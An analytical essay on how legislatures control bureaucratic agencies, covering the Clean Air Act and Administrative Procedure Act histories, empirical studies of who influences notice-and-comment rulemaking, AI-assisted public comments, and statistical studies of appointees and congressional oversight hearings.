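A duty to explain rules does little to make an agency issue them. Courts rarely interfere when an agency declines to start a rulemaking, so an agency that does nothing usually avoids the work of justifying itself. If a legislature fears inaction, the duty may make the problem worse.

Explanations also don't reveal an agency's aims to a reviewer who doesn't already know them. In Stephenson's first example, the court knows that OSHA considers saving 12 lives enough to justify the rule. If OSHA's real threshold were 8, a record worth four lives would show only that the rule saves at least 12, and the court would be wrong to uphold it. Stephenson acknowledges that he assumes the court knows the threshold, and he thinks this is reasonable where judges and agencies deal with each other regularly.

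The duty also does not ensure that policy follows what Congress wanted. The judges chose the threshold of 18 lives, and Congress may have been content with 12. Keller (2009), in *Depoliticizing Judicial Review of Agency Rulemaking*, argues that *State Farm* and the hard look doctrine give judges so much room to strike down rules that review becomes political. A reasons requirement can therefore replace drift caused by the agency with drift caused by judges.

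Finally, an agency can't give a good reason for a choice that is reasonable but arbitrary. Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Thin rationality review* that rational agencies often have good grounds for deciding in ways that look inaccurate or arbitrary, for instance when finding the best answer isn't worth the resources it would take. In 1992 an appeals court struck down an OSHA rule that set exposure limits for 428 workplace chemicals, because OSHA had not explained each limit. The judges accepted that OSHA lacked the resources to analyse every substance in detail, but held that the statute required it to. The ruling restored the limits that OSHA had adopted in 1971.

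## Case histories: the Clean Air Act and the Administrative Procedure Act

The formal models assume that legislators choose procedures for their effect on policy. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast looked for evidence of this in the history of the US air pollution laws of the 1970s and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

### The dispute over clean air

Federal air pollution law has repeatedly raised the questions of how clean the air should be and whether old or new factories should bear the cost. In the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress directed the new Environmental Protection Agency to set national limits on pollution in the air and emission standards for new plants, while states wrote the plans for existing plants. Congress imposed few procedures on the agency's rulemaking. According to McCubbins and colleagues, this flexibility was useful because nobody knew how much pollution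 could technically be cut or what it would cost.

The amendments didn't clearly settle what should happen where the air was already cleaner than the national limits. The agency concluded that a state could let such air get dirtier as long as it stayed within the limits. The Sierra Club sued, and in 1972 Judge Pratt of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the agency had to reject any state plan that allowed clean air to deteriorate significantly. The Supreme Court divided equally on the case in 1973, which left the ruling in force.

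In 1974 the agency responded with rules that sorted clean areas into three classes. In the first, almost any change in air quality counted as significant. The second allowed moderate growth, and the third allowed the air to deteriorate as far as the national limits. A company that wanted to build a large plant in a clean area needed advance approval and had to install the best available control technology.

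McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress had not agreed to such a policy in 1970. Pratt relied on five pieces of legislative history, and only one was a congressional document from before the amendments. That document, a Senate committee report, said deterioration should not be permitted unless there was no available alternative. McCubbins and colleagues think the committee was only asking for the best technology. They add that Congress argued over the policy for five years, which would be odd if members had already agreed on it. But members could have agreed to keep clean air clean and still fought for years over the details.

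### Why Congress kept the court's policy

If the authors are right, the court had moved policy away from a bargain, and the veto problem described earlier explains why Congress didn't move it back. They infer what each side wanted mostly from the places its members represented, and check this against the bills. In 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the responsible House committee came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest, compared with two of the 15 on the Senate committee, where rural states had a majority. The authors conclude that the House wanted strict long-run standards and protection for existing factories, and that the Senate cared less about both and the president least.

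The court's policy suited the House. Controlling pollution usually costs less in a new plant than in an old one, so companies facing only the national limits might have closed old plants in Ohio and built new ones in Wyoming. The 1974 rules made this more expensive. The Nixon administration asked Congress to remove the requirement, but any change needed the House's consent. A bill failed on the last day of the 1976 session, and the law that passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the agency's 1974 rules.

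The Senate's votes fit this account less well. In 1976 Senator William Scott proposed that the Act require nothing stricter than the national limits while a commission studied the question. That would have suspended the court's policy, and the Senate rejected it 74 to 17. A similar amendment from Senator James Allen lost 59 to 23. Senators who disliked the policy may have voted this way because they knew the House would refuse to give it up. Or most senators may have wanted the policy all along, in which case Pratt had read the 1970 law correctly. McCubbins and colleagues rightly say that the 1977 law can't show that Congress intended the policy in 1970, but it can't rule that out either.

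Their account also depends on the House being the stricter chamber. They admit this is controversial, since many people thought the Senate was stricter because its 1970 bill put less weight on costs, but they argue that the House bill gave the agency more authority and allowed fewer exemptions.

Even if their reading is right, the episode differs from the theory's central case because the agency carried out the 1970 bargain until an outside group, the Sierra Club, sued and won. The lawsuit worked as a fire alarm, but it moved policy away from what Congress had supposedly agreed to.

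### The procedures of 1977

The House proposed subjecting the agency's rules to hearings with cross-examination, a stricter standard of evidence in court and a veto by either chamber alone. None of these survived negotiations with the Senate, which had proposed no such changes. The final law did require a fuller written record. The agency had to publish the data behind a proposed rule, file the drafts it sent to the White House budget office, and explain any important departure from the advice of its scientific reviewers.

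McCubbins and colleagues think that elaborate procedures favour established industries over new ones, because an unbuilt plant has no one to represent it at a hearing on the standards for new plants. The Senate limited this advantage by keeping a simple procedure for the agency's review of state plans, which contained most of the rules for existing plants. McCubbins and colleagues have less evidence than they suggest that established industries asked for the changes. Two of the three witnesses they cite spoke for shopping centres and home builders, which depend on new construction.

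Another dispute was over who would represent the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in court. The Justice Department, which is closely tied to the president, handled the EPA's cases and had defended the agency's original position against the Sierra Club. The House wanted the agency to argue most of its own cases. Congress left the department in charge but gave the agency's lawyers a formal part in planning the cases.

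The other dispute was over car warranties. The 1970 law required manufacturers to guarantee pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles, and independent mechanics feared that owners would take their cars only to dealers until the warranty ended. The House proposed cutting the warranty to 18 months or 18,000 miles and letting the agency lengthen it only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed. The Commission had already warned that long warranties might harm competition, so its veto would probably have kept them short. Congress settled on two years or 24,000 miles and dropped the veto.

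McCubbins and colleagues call this history a "natural experiment" for their theory, but it has no comparison. It shows that legislators fought over procedure as though it were policy. McCubbins and colleagues concede, however, that most attempts to gain an advantage this way failed because other legislators saw what the proposals would do. The history ends with the 1977 law, so it can't show whether the new procedures changed the agency's decisions.

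In 1977 Congress tightened the EPA's procedures under the Clean Air Act and also reduced the agency's discretion by writing long, specific rules for areas with clean air into the statute, so it did not use procedure as a substitute for statutory detail.

### Why New Deal Democrats changed sides

*The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast 1999) applies the theory to the statute that requires notice and comment. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal created agencies with wide powers over business and few required procedures. Republicans, many southern Democrats and the American Bar Association wanted limits on the agencies, while New Deal Democrats, mostly from the North, resisted. In Roosevelt's first two years in office, judges issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws, and stricter procedures would have given them more grounds to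 intervene.

In 1940 the opponents got the Walter–Logan bill through Congress. It would have let anyone with a substantial interest demand a new hearing on a rule less than three years old, and let a federal appeals court review rules directly. It exempted most agencies that predated Roosevelt. When the House passed the bill, Republicans voted for it 151 to 2 and southern Democrats 84 to 21, while northern Democrats voted against it 71 to 45. Roosevelt vetoed the bill, and the House failed to override the veto.

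Six years later Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act without a recorded vote, and New Deal Democrats supported it. McNollgast attributes their support to a change in their political prospects. Roosevelt had died in 1945, and a Republican seemed likely to win the presidency in 1948. Such a president could undo much of the New Deal by appointing hostile officials, without any new statute. Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices and 184 lower-court judges, so New Dealers had less to fear from the courts. The delay caused by procedures would now protect their own policies.

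Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Republican president could move policy 4 units away from what New Dealers want without procedural requirements on agencies, but only 1 unit with them. Under a friendly president, the procedures would cause delays that New Dealers consider as bad as a 1-unit shift in policy. New Dealers would then lose 1 unit with procedures whoever wins, while without procedures they would lose 4 units under a Republican and nothing under a friendly president. Procedures are therefore better for them if the chance of a Republican president exceeds one in four. Someone who put that chance at 10 percent in 1940 and 50 percent in 1946 would have gone from opposing procedures to supporting them, even with the same views about fairness.

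By this logic, Republicans should have hesitated to bind a president they hoped to elect. McNollgast answers that Republicans weren't sure of winning, and that the Act would slow new regulation in the meantime. If they did win, McNollgast adds, they would probably control Congress too and could repeal New Deal statutes. This is plausible, but if Republicans had opposed the Act, their wish to leave their own president free would have explained their opposition equally well.

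McNollgast also notes that courts blocked some of the Reagan administration's attempts to roll back rules. The airbag decision of 1983, for example, shows that the Administrative Procedure Act could protect existing policy, but not that anyone voted for it in 1946 for that reason.

Because there was no recorded vote on the Act, McNollgast analyses the 1940 votes on the Walter–Logan bill instead. The analysis uses two scores that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal derived from members' voting records, one for economic policy and one for civil rights. The economic score strongly predicted support for the bill, but the civil rights score did not, although the model implied that both would matter.

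McNollgast concludes that individual rights were not the sole objective, a modest claim that is probably true. But the civil rights score mostly reflects regional divisions, so it is a poor measure of how much a member cared about fair hearings for businesses. Members who did probably had conservative economic scores as well. The votes also show only who wanted procedural limits in 1940, which doesn't explain the puzzle of why New Dealers accepted them in 1946.

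### Rights, compromise and fear of dictatorship

Lawyers have usually described the Administrative Procedure Act as a codification of fair practices that courts had been working out case by case. In 1939 the attorney general set up a committee to study agency procedure. Walter Gellhorn, who directed its staff, recalled that the process ended in "happy accord". According to *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022), the committee's investigators wrote 27 studies of agencies, which provided the Act's "intellectual foundation".

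George Shepherd's 1996 history instead calls the Act a "fierce compromise". As Dudley (2022) summarises it, coalitions shifted repeatedly between 1937 and 1946, and the bar association at first wanted a special court to oversee agencies. According to Shepherd, Republicans grudgingly supported the final bill and offered no amendments because they feared upsetting the deal. The political scientist Martin Shapiro sees a compromise in the Act's contents, with conservatives getting courtlike procedures for decisions against particular people or firms and liberals getting light procedures for general rules. Shepherd worked as a research assistant on McNollgast's project before publishing his own history, so the two accounts aren't independent.

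Eskridge and Ferejohn (2023) write that everyone agrees the APA was a compromise among powerful interests, but Rabkin disagrees in *The Origins of the APA*. He argues that it mostly extended what the bar association had demanded, and that it owed more to a dissenting minority of the attorney general's committee than to the majority. He also doubts that procedure threatened the New Deal. In 1937 Roosevelt himself endorsed a plan to separate agencies' judges from their prosecutors more completely than the Walter–Logan bill would have.

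Rabkin takes the critics' talk of the rule of law seriously. Roscoe Pound, the Harvard law dean who led the bar association's committee in 1938, compared the trend in federal agencies to dictatorship in Europe. Kovacs also argues, in *Avoiding Authoritarianism in the Administrative Procedure Act*, that fear of authoritarian rule shaped the Act. Rabkin's case is strongest on hearings for individual parties and weaker on the Walter–Logan bill as a whole, which looks like an attack on the New Deal because it reopened recent rules and spared most older agencies.

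Scholars disagree partly because they ask different questions. The law professor Jerry Mashaw wrote about the competing "stories" that scholars tell of how law develops. In a comment on his paper, Sunstein contrasts lawyers who look for the logic of judge-made law with economists who explain regulation by the self-interest of people in the legislative process. A concern for fairness may explain why the Administrative Procedure Act requires notice and impartial hearings, while electoral fears explain why it passed in 1946. McNollgast accepts that the Act served both purposes.

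### What would separate the explanations

A single case history can refute a sweeping claim, such as that nobody fought over the Administrative Procedure Act. It is much less useful for showing how much each motive mattered, because a legislator can want both to make hearings fair and to protect the New Deal, and the main facts fit every account.

| Fact | Protecting New Deal policy | Protecting individual rights | Compromise between parties |
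|---|---|---|---|
| No act until 1946 | New Dealers felt safe while Roosevelt lived | The study and then the war delayed it | Neither side could win alone |
| No recorded dissent in 1946 | Each group gained something | Members broadly agreed | Nobody wanted to upset the deal |
| Light procedures for rules, heavier ones for individual cases | Notice of a rule was enough to alert Congress | People need most protection when an agency acts against them | Each side won one part |

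Private letters from 1945 and 1946 would be better evidence than speeches, because a Democrat who feared a Republican president had little reason to say so in public. The timing of proposals is also evidence. In January 1941, just after Roosevelt won a third term, the majority of the attorney general's committee recommended its own procedural statute. Most of the committee's members had held senior legal posts under the New Deal. Some New Dealers therefore accepted procedural limits before they had much reason to fear losing the presidency, although their bill was milder than the minority's.

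The differences between that 1941 bill and the Act are better evidence of what New Dealers wanted. If they wanted protection from a hostile president, we would expect the Act to add provisions that make it harder for new officials to reverse policy, such as stronger court control over how agencies interpret their statutes. If they wanted fairness, we would expect it to add safeguards for people in hearings. Rabkin reports one addition of the second kind, strict limits on private contacts between hearing officers and others in the agency. A full comparison would have to cover the other differences.

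Comparing many legislatures would test McNollgast's account better than studying any single one. If the account is right, a governing party should accept general procedural limits when it expects to lose control of the executive and resist them when it expects to keep control. If legislators mainly want to protect individuals, the party's electoral prospects should make little difference.

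## Who comments on proposed rules and whose comments change them

The case histories do not settle whether deck-stacking works. It works only if the groups a statute favours take part in the agency's procedure and the agency changes its decisions for them. Political scientists have mostly looked for evidence of this in notice and comment, because the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule are all public.

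### Medicare's new fees for doctors

Steven Balla tested the deck-stacking prediction directly in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998). Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, had been paying doctors roughly what they customarily charged, which favoured surgeons over family doctors. In 1989 Congress ordered a new fee schedule based on the resources each service takes, which was expected to move money from specialists who perform procedures to doctors who mostly examine and advise patients. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, published a proposed schedule on July 5, 1991, took comments, and published the final version on November 25.

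Balla found that the agency was more responsive to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to the doctors the reform was meant to help. If notice and comment had stacked the deck in favor of the intended beneficiaries, the agency should have responded most to them.

He concludes only that Congress did not influence the agency through this procedure. Congress had other ways to do so. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the proposed fees two weeks after they came out, and legislators who heard from angry surgeons may have wanted the agency to give way. Congress could also pass a law. In 1997 the agency proposed a new formula for doctors' office expenses, and Relias Media's *Practice expense battle shifts back to HCFA* describes how Congress delayed it while approving a "down payment" on the shift of money that primary care doctors wanted.

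Another, more innocent explanation for the finding is that the reform's winners had already got much of what they wanted from the statute and the proposal, so they had less to ask for. Balla's result counts against the idea that comments pushed this rule further toward the favoured doctors, but it doesn't show that those doctors lost overall, and it comes from a single reform.

### Business commenters and everyone else

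Larger samples give similar results. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from business influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence on rules where it made up a larger share of the commenters. This makes it less likely that a few unusual rules produced the result, but it doesn't explain why business does better.

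One reason is that the other side often doesn't comment. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency proceedings on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, which are the ones an agency must answer to satisfy a court. The people the rules were meant to protect and the groups representing them filed a few general comments.

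Money also affects who comments. In the working draft *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected all 264,709 comments on proposed rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis, and matched 52,672 of them to organisations whose wealth they could measure. About 12 percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of non-profits outside banking. Non-profits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, and those that didn't had about $9 million.

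Carpenter and colleagues measured a comment's success by looking for phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Wealthier banks and other companies scored higher, but organisations with more members did not. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more matching words in the final rule, and every ten additional technical finance terms with about one more. Among publicly traded companies, the technical and legal content of comments accounted for much of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and spending on lobbyists accounted for little of it.

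A commenter's score on this measure may rise even when the agency repeats its argument only to reject it, because the published text of a final rule includes the agency's answers to comments. A long comment also contains more technical terms and more phrases that could match. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the agency and the commenter may have copied from the same source. They checked the highest-scoring comments by hand and found real changes behind them, though not only for rich commenters. For example, Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to extend limits on banks' investments to the investments of their top employees, and the Commission did so.

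Earlier studies of the same Commission disagree about whether wealthier organisations have more influence. Carpenter and colleagues cite Ban and You, who found that organisations that devoted more resources to lobbying were more likely to be named in its final rules, though being named is a weaker test of influence than getting a rule changed. They also cite Rashin, who read thousands of comments and found no link between an organisation's resources and its success.

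Besides money, connections and coalitions also help commenters. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) analysed about 2,000 comments and found that groups did better if they had hired former agency officials as lobbyists. In a Niskanen Center interview programme, Dwidar reports that agencies are more likely to change rules for coalitions whose members represent different kinds of people. Poorly funded groups may therefore be able to gain influence by forming such coalitions, although assembling one takes effort.

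All these studies depend on identifying which commenters are independent of business. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, in *Hall of Mirrors*, show how hard this is, using federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. After a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more than other non-profits' did. The agency's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's comments when the company's grantees had commented. The grants are legal but hard to trace, so officials may not know about them. The group in the earlier pollution example, which claimed to speak for households while power companies paid it, illustrates the problem. A non-profit may get a grant because it already agreed with the company, but an official who treats the two as independent is mistaken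 either way.

### Meetings before the proposal

By the time an agency publishes a proposal, its staff have often spent a year or more on it. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) compares lobbying before and after that point at the Federal Reserve Board. After Dodd-Frank, the Board published logs of its staff's meetings with outsiders, which agencies rarely do. Libgober identified 614 meetings with publicly traded companies while rules were in development, and 736 comments from such companies.

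He measured the benefit by share prices. If a rule turns out better for a company than investors expected, the company's shares should rise within minutes of the announcement. He knew the exact announcement time for 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones, and he compared companies that had lobbied with similar competitors that had not.

Half an hour after a proposal came out, shares of companies that had lobbied the staff in meetings were up by about half a standard deviation of their normal price movement, worth more than $4 billion in total. Their closest competitors' shares also rose, but by about a quarter of a standard deviation less. For comments on final rules, the commenters' shares moved almost exactly like those of their closest competitors.

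The comments may still have had an effect. Libgober also read the first three requests in each of 215 comment letters. About three quarters of the companies got at least part of something they asked for, though only 5 percent got all three requests in full. A concession such as a later starting date also helps a company's competitors, so comparing the company with them can't show that benefit.

Libgober tested random times as well as the real announcements, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the price movements. But companies may ask for meetings on the rules where they stand to gain most, or where the staff already lean their way. He calls the claim that the meetings caused the gains plausible but more speculative.

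One of his cases shows how early decisions survive. Dodd-Frank required the Board to ensure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable. Banks and their allies suggested flexible standards, while merchants and consumer groups wanted a cap as close to zero as possible. The staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs and proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment, the median cost in the survey. Several of the Board's governors were uneasy about setting prices at all. The proposal drew about 11,000 comments, hearings in Congress and a repeal bill that almost passed the Senate. The final rule raised the cap to about 21 cents, the cost at the 80th percentile of the same survey. The comments and political pressure apparently led to the higher cap, against the wishes of merchants and consumer groups, but did not change the decision to have one.

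Three staff members attended more than half of the outside meetings on that rule, while the Board's chairman, Ben Bernanke, attended one. Carpenter and colleagues add that large banks got individual meetings and small banks got none, although small banks feared that a cap meant for larger banks would lower their own fees.

### What lobbyists and officials think works

Few researchers have asked participants directly. Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied 19 transport rules on which the agency had asked for comments before it wrote a proposal. Her team tried to telephone 230 people who had commented, and 133 agreed to take part. She also interviewed 15 officials, who told her that agencies use this early round of comments to gather information, test ideas and find a form of regulation that people will accept.

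About 65 percent of the respondents thought their written comment had helped influence the agency. Almost 40 percent had also talked to officials privately, usually face to face, and about half of those thought the conversation had a moderate or large effect. State and federal officials, the largest group that lobbied privately, rated their own influence highest, and business lobbyists rated theirs lowest. Yackee also cites John Chubb's 1983 interviews with energy lobbyists, who overwhelmingly considered informal contact more effective than comments or testimony.

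Respondents may overstate their own influence, so Yackee also checked whether each one got what he or she wanted. Her coders recorded whether the agency moved toward more or less regulation between its first announcement and its proposal or withdrawal. The predicted chance that it moved in a respondent's direction was 58 percent without private contact and 82 percent with it. Respondents' belief that their written comments had influence did not predict whether they got what they wanted.

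The difference is large, but it concerns only the direction of a rule, and the 126 usable answers cover just 19 rules. Everyone on the winning side counts as successful, including people whose calls had no effect. Lobbyists may also be more likely to call an agency that seems sympathetic. Yackee's controls for the rule's importance and for other kinds of lobbying make some explanations less likely, but they don't address the possibility that lobbyists choose sympathetic agencies.

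### Why changes to a proposal can mislead

Most of these studies treat the proposal as what the agency would have done if nobody had commented, but officials who expect comments may already have adjusted the proposal. Suppose an agency left to itself would set a standard at a strictness of 8, and firms want 2.

| What happens | Proposed standard | Final standard | Shift that a study of comments records | Shift that firms caused |
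|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody lobbies | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Comments persuade the agency | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| The agency asks for more than it wants and then retreats | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Firms persuade the staff before the notice | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The second and third cases look identical in the record. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* cites a 2007 paper in which Shapiro suggested that agencies "over-propose" in this way so they can appear responsive later. They may also look for minor points to concede while keeping the main design. In the Niskanen Center programme, Rachel Potter describes other ways agencies protect themselves, such as writing complicated proposals and allowing little time for comment when they face pressure from interest groups.

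An agency also has a legal reason to settle a rule's content before proposing it. Courts often object when a final rule goes beyond what the proposal announced, so an official who learns something important from a comment may have to start the rulemaking process again. Yackee notes that the Transportation Department required officials to put a summary of private contacts on the public record once a proposal was published, but not before.

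Libgober has modelled agencies that choose their proposals strategically. Devin Judge-Lord's *Formalizing the Theory* points out that the model predicts a change in every rule that receives comments, but many such rules don't change. Commenters may be unsure what the agency will accept, or they may be writing for another reader, such as a court. Murphy (2014) argues that notice and comment is, "to a rounding error", a way to build a record for judges. On this view, a comment from a well-funded trade association can matter even if the agency changes nothing after reading it, because the agency expected the lawsuit and wrote its proposal accordingly. Studies of changes made after the notice can't measure this kind of influence, which is open only to groups that can afford to sue.

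### Mass comments and comments written by AI

Most comments are short messages that organisations draft for individuals or prompt them to send. Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that 100 organisations mobilised more than 80 percent of public comments, and that most of these organisations were public interest groups working in the same coalitions. Companies rarely run such campaigns. When private interests do, their side tends to have more success, but he warns in his *Conclusion* that they probably campaign where they expect to win.

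Like an agency's long record, a mass campaign is informative partly because it takes work, and AI systems remove most of that work. In June 2026, Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quoted a Bloomberg report that plans for energy projects and environmental rules were attracting large numbers of comments, often produced with automation and AI, and that some agencies were considering systems to screen them. How common this is remains unclear. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran the comments in two telecommunications proceedings through an AI detector and found very few that AI had written. But one of the proceedings had only 61 comments, and specialised proceedings like these are unlikely targets for a mass campaign. (The Institute says that Claude, an AI system, wrote the post.)

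AI could also help people without lawyers write comments. In *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps 2026), participants drafted comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier at every level of education, and the comments written with it were rated higher in quality. It did not improve people's understanding of the policy, which still depended mainly on their education. If agencies respond to technical content, as the Dodd-Frank data suggest, easier writing may do little to help these commenters. The polished letters may even mislead officials who take good writing as a sign that the author knows the subject.

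Congress is considering a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), that would help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments. Mass comments are "a vital part of the regulatory process", according to its text. Some agencies already use AI. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, analyses comments with a generative AI tool. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI's help. Public Citizen, a consumer group, notes that agencies could also use AI to write their replies.

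Senior officials seldom read most comments. According to Libgober, junior lawyers at the Federal Reserve often sorted them by theme, and some other agencies paid contractors to do it. An AI tool that sorts comments therefore replaces a step that already kept most of them from senior officials. The legal danger is that the tool drops an unusual comment that raised a serious objection, and the agency never answers it. Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues warn in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking* that using AI to remove spam may also make the public see the process as less legitimate.

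Sorting comments faster doesn't help when an agency never asks for them. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted 182 final rules that skipped notice and comment, out of roughly 600 from six science agencies in the first six months of President Trump's second term. In *No Further Comment*, Balla and Bunea (2026) accept that the comment process may need reform but argue that some current efforts to change it threaten practices that support good government.

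## Statistical comparisons of agencies under different controls

Studies of comments can show who changed a particular rule, but not whether agencies under tighter controls behave differently from those under looser ones. Testing that requires agencies with different controls and an output that means the same thing in each, and both are hard to find. An agency that starts with a board usually keeps it, and no common scale exists for comparing an air quality rule with a decision to block a merger. Notice and comment is even harder to study this way because it applies to nearly every agency.

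### Appointees, boards and federal grants

In *Agency Design and Political Control*, Berry and Gersen asked whether some kinds of agency send more money to a district when its representative gains political influence. They compared agencies by their spending, tracking what each federal agency outside defence spent in each of the 435 congressional districts from 1984 to 2007. This gave them about 195,000 yearly observations.

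Berry and Gersen compared each agency's spending in a district with its spending in the same district in other years, because comparing different districts would be misleading. The housing department, for example, spends mostly in cities, which elect Democrats, so its grants would look partisan even if officials ignored politics.

The main measure of agency design was the share of an agency's top posts held by political appointees rather than senior career officials. In 1984 it was 3 percent at NASA, the space agency, and 64 percent at the Department of Education. At an agency with an average share, a district received about 5 percent more when its representative belonged to the president's party. A share 22 percentage points higher added roughly 6.7 points to that gain. At the agencies with the fewest appointees, having a representative from the president's party made no detectable difference.

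The kind of appointee mattered too. Agencies with many appointees chosen by the president alone favoured the president's party, while those with many Senate-confirmed appointees favoured the House majority. Berry and Gersen argue that a rival explanation would have to account for both patterns. The second pattern is a little odd, though, because the Senate confirms the appointees but the House majority's districts gain.

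Presidents may also put appointees where they expect them to be useful. Earlier research suggests that they put them in agencies likely to resist, in which case the true effect is larger than the estimate. The result is fairly good evidence that choosing the agent changes what the agent does, but it concerns grants, and Berry and Gersen say that rulemaking may work quite differently.

Other design features showed few reliable effects. Agencies under a board or commission seemed more responsive to the House majority, but the data included only four. These also tended to have fixed terms and limits on the president's power to dismiss their heads, so it was unclear which feature was responsible. *Trump v. Slaughter* may help future researchers separate these features, since many boards have lost their protection against dismissal but still exist.

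A control can also narrow the range of an agency's choices without moving the average. Anderson and Potoski (2013) tested for both effects in a draft paper, *How Administrative Procedures Shape Agency Policy and Its Variability*, using counts of new grants from 77 agencies between 1983 and 2002. They scored each agency's insulation from politics on features such as whether it had a board, whether its head served a fixed term and who could be appointed. More insulated agencies were no less responsive to legislators' political circumstances, but their grants varied more than the model predicted.

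The size of this second effect depends heavily on the method. One extra point of insulation, on a scale from about −0.5 to 2.6, implies about 65 percent more variance in one version of the model and about 9 percent more in a version that accounts for earlier grants. Anderson and Potoski interpret the extra variation as a sign of a wider range of options. Even if they are right, the variation could come from experts following the evidence or from officials favouring friends, the two possibilities Bawn's legislators have to weigh.

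The two studies disagree about whether insulation makes agencies less responsive, and I suspect much of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by "insulation". Both use data that the political scientist David Lewis collected. Yet the Corporation for National and Community Service, which funds volunteer programmes, is the most insulated agency on Anderson and Potoski's scale and among the most politicised in Berry and Gersen's data. Berry and Gersen's data rank it that way because appointees fill most of its top posts.

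State governments offer a cleaner comparison because their agencies often do the same job under different procedures. In 1999 Potoski studied state air pollution agencies, all of which work under the Clean Air Act. He examined why politicians choose particular procedures, which tests theories like Bawn's about legislators' motives, but his study does not show whether those procedures brought the air rules closer to what the politicians wanted.

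### What a count of hearings can show

Researchers have more data on oversight, because Congress publishes its hearings. In a 2013 article, Steven Balla and Christopher Deering sorted hearings into patrols and alarms and found that patrols were more common, contrary to what McCubbins and Schwartz had led many readers to expect. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because many alarms never produce a hearing. A legislator can answer an alarm with a phone call, and an affected company can take its complaint to court.

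Members of Congress also write to agencies and take part in rulemaking, which Kenneth Lowande and Rachel Potter have studied. According to *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill 2025), research on these contacts finds that they mostly reflect district concerns rather than ideological disagreement with the agency.

Robert McGrath found that congressional committees hold more hearings when they disagree with an agency. That fits the idea that oversight responds to agency drift, but it doesn't explain why Congress holds so many hearings when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. MacDonald and McGrath examined hearing days in each chamber from 1947 to 2010, when the average was 292 a year. In the first two years after a party regained control of both the presidency and a chamber, the chamber held about 85 more hearing days a year than in later years of one-party control,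 which made hearings about as frequent as under divided government.

In "retrospective oversight", a committee that has objected to an agency's decisions for years can ask newly installed, friendly officials to reverse course without passing a law. Under President Reagan, for example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought far fewer enforcement cases after a new official took over its legal office, though neither the law nor the rules had changed. Democrats who wanted more cases in 1993 could get them without a new law if Reagan's successors cooperated.

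If this explanation is right, there should be more hearings when the other party has held the presidency for longer. The model predicts about 450 hearing days a year in the House after one four-year term and more than 625 after twelve years. Committees also concentrated on agencies whose ideology was close to their own. MacDonald and McGrath acknowledge that none of this shows directly that agencies changed policy. The results do show that a count of hearings can't measure conflict, since committees hold many hearings both when they are fighting an agency and when they expect it to help.

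### The agency that never needs punishing

Hearings are also a poor measure of control because, as discussed with the base closings, an agency that expects punishment may avoid provoking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three agencies would each move policy 3 units from what their committees want if nobody watched them.

| What the agency expects | Hearings | How far it moves policy |
|---|---|---|
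| Certain and severe punishment | 0 | 0.5 |
| Some chance of punishment | 20 | 1.5 |
| No punishment | 0 | 3.0 |

The first committee reduced drift by 2.5 units without holding any hearings, and a comparison of agencies that did and didn't face hearings would miss that reduction. The agency that faced hearings moved policy by 1.5 units, and the two that faced none moved it by 1.75 on average, so a researcher would conclude that hearings have a small effect. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the first and third committees look identical in the public record.

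In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin tried to avoid this problem by asking officials, who presumably know which threats they take seriously. They surveyed 6,690 federal executives in 2007 and 2008 and received 2,225 replies from 128 agencies. Respondents rated how much the White House and congressional committees influenced their agency's policy, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw the agency.

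The more committees oversaw an agency, the more influence its executives thought the White House had relative to Congress. Going from one or two committees to three or four raised the White House's perceived advantage by 0.22 on a scale from −4 to 4, or almost a third of a standard deviation. Among executives within the same agency, the difference was only about 0.07. The Department of Homeland Security is an extreme case, with 108 committees and subcommittees claiming some jurisdiction over it.

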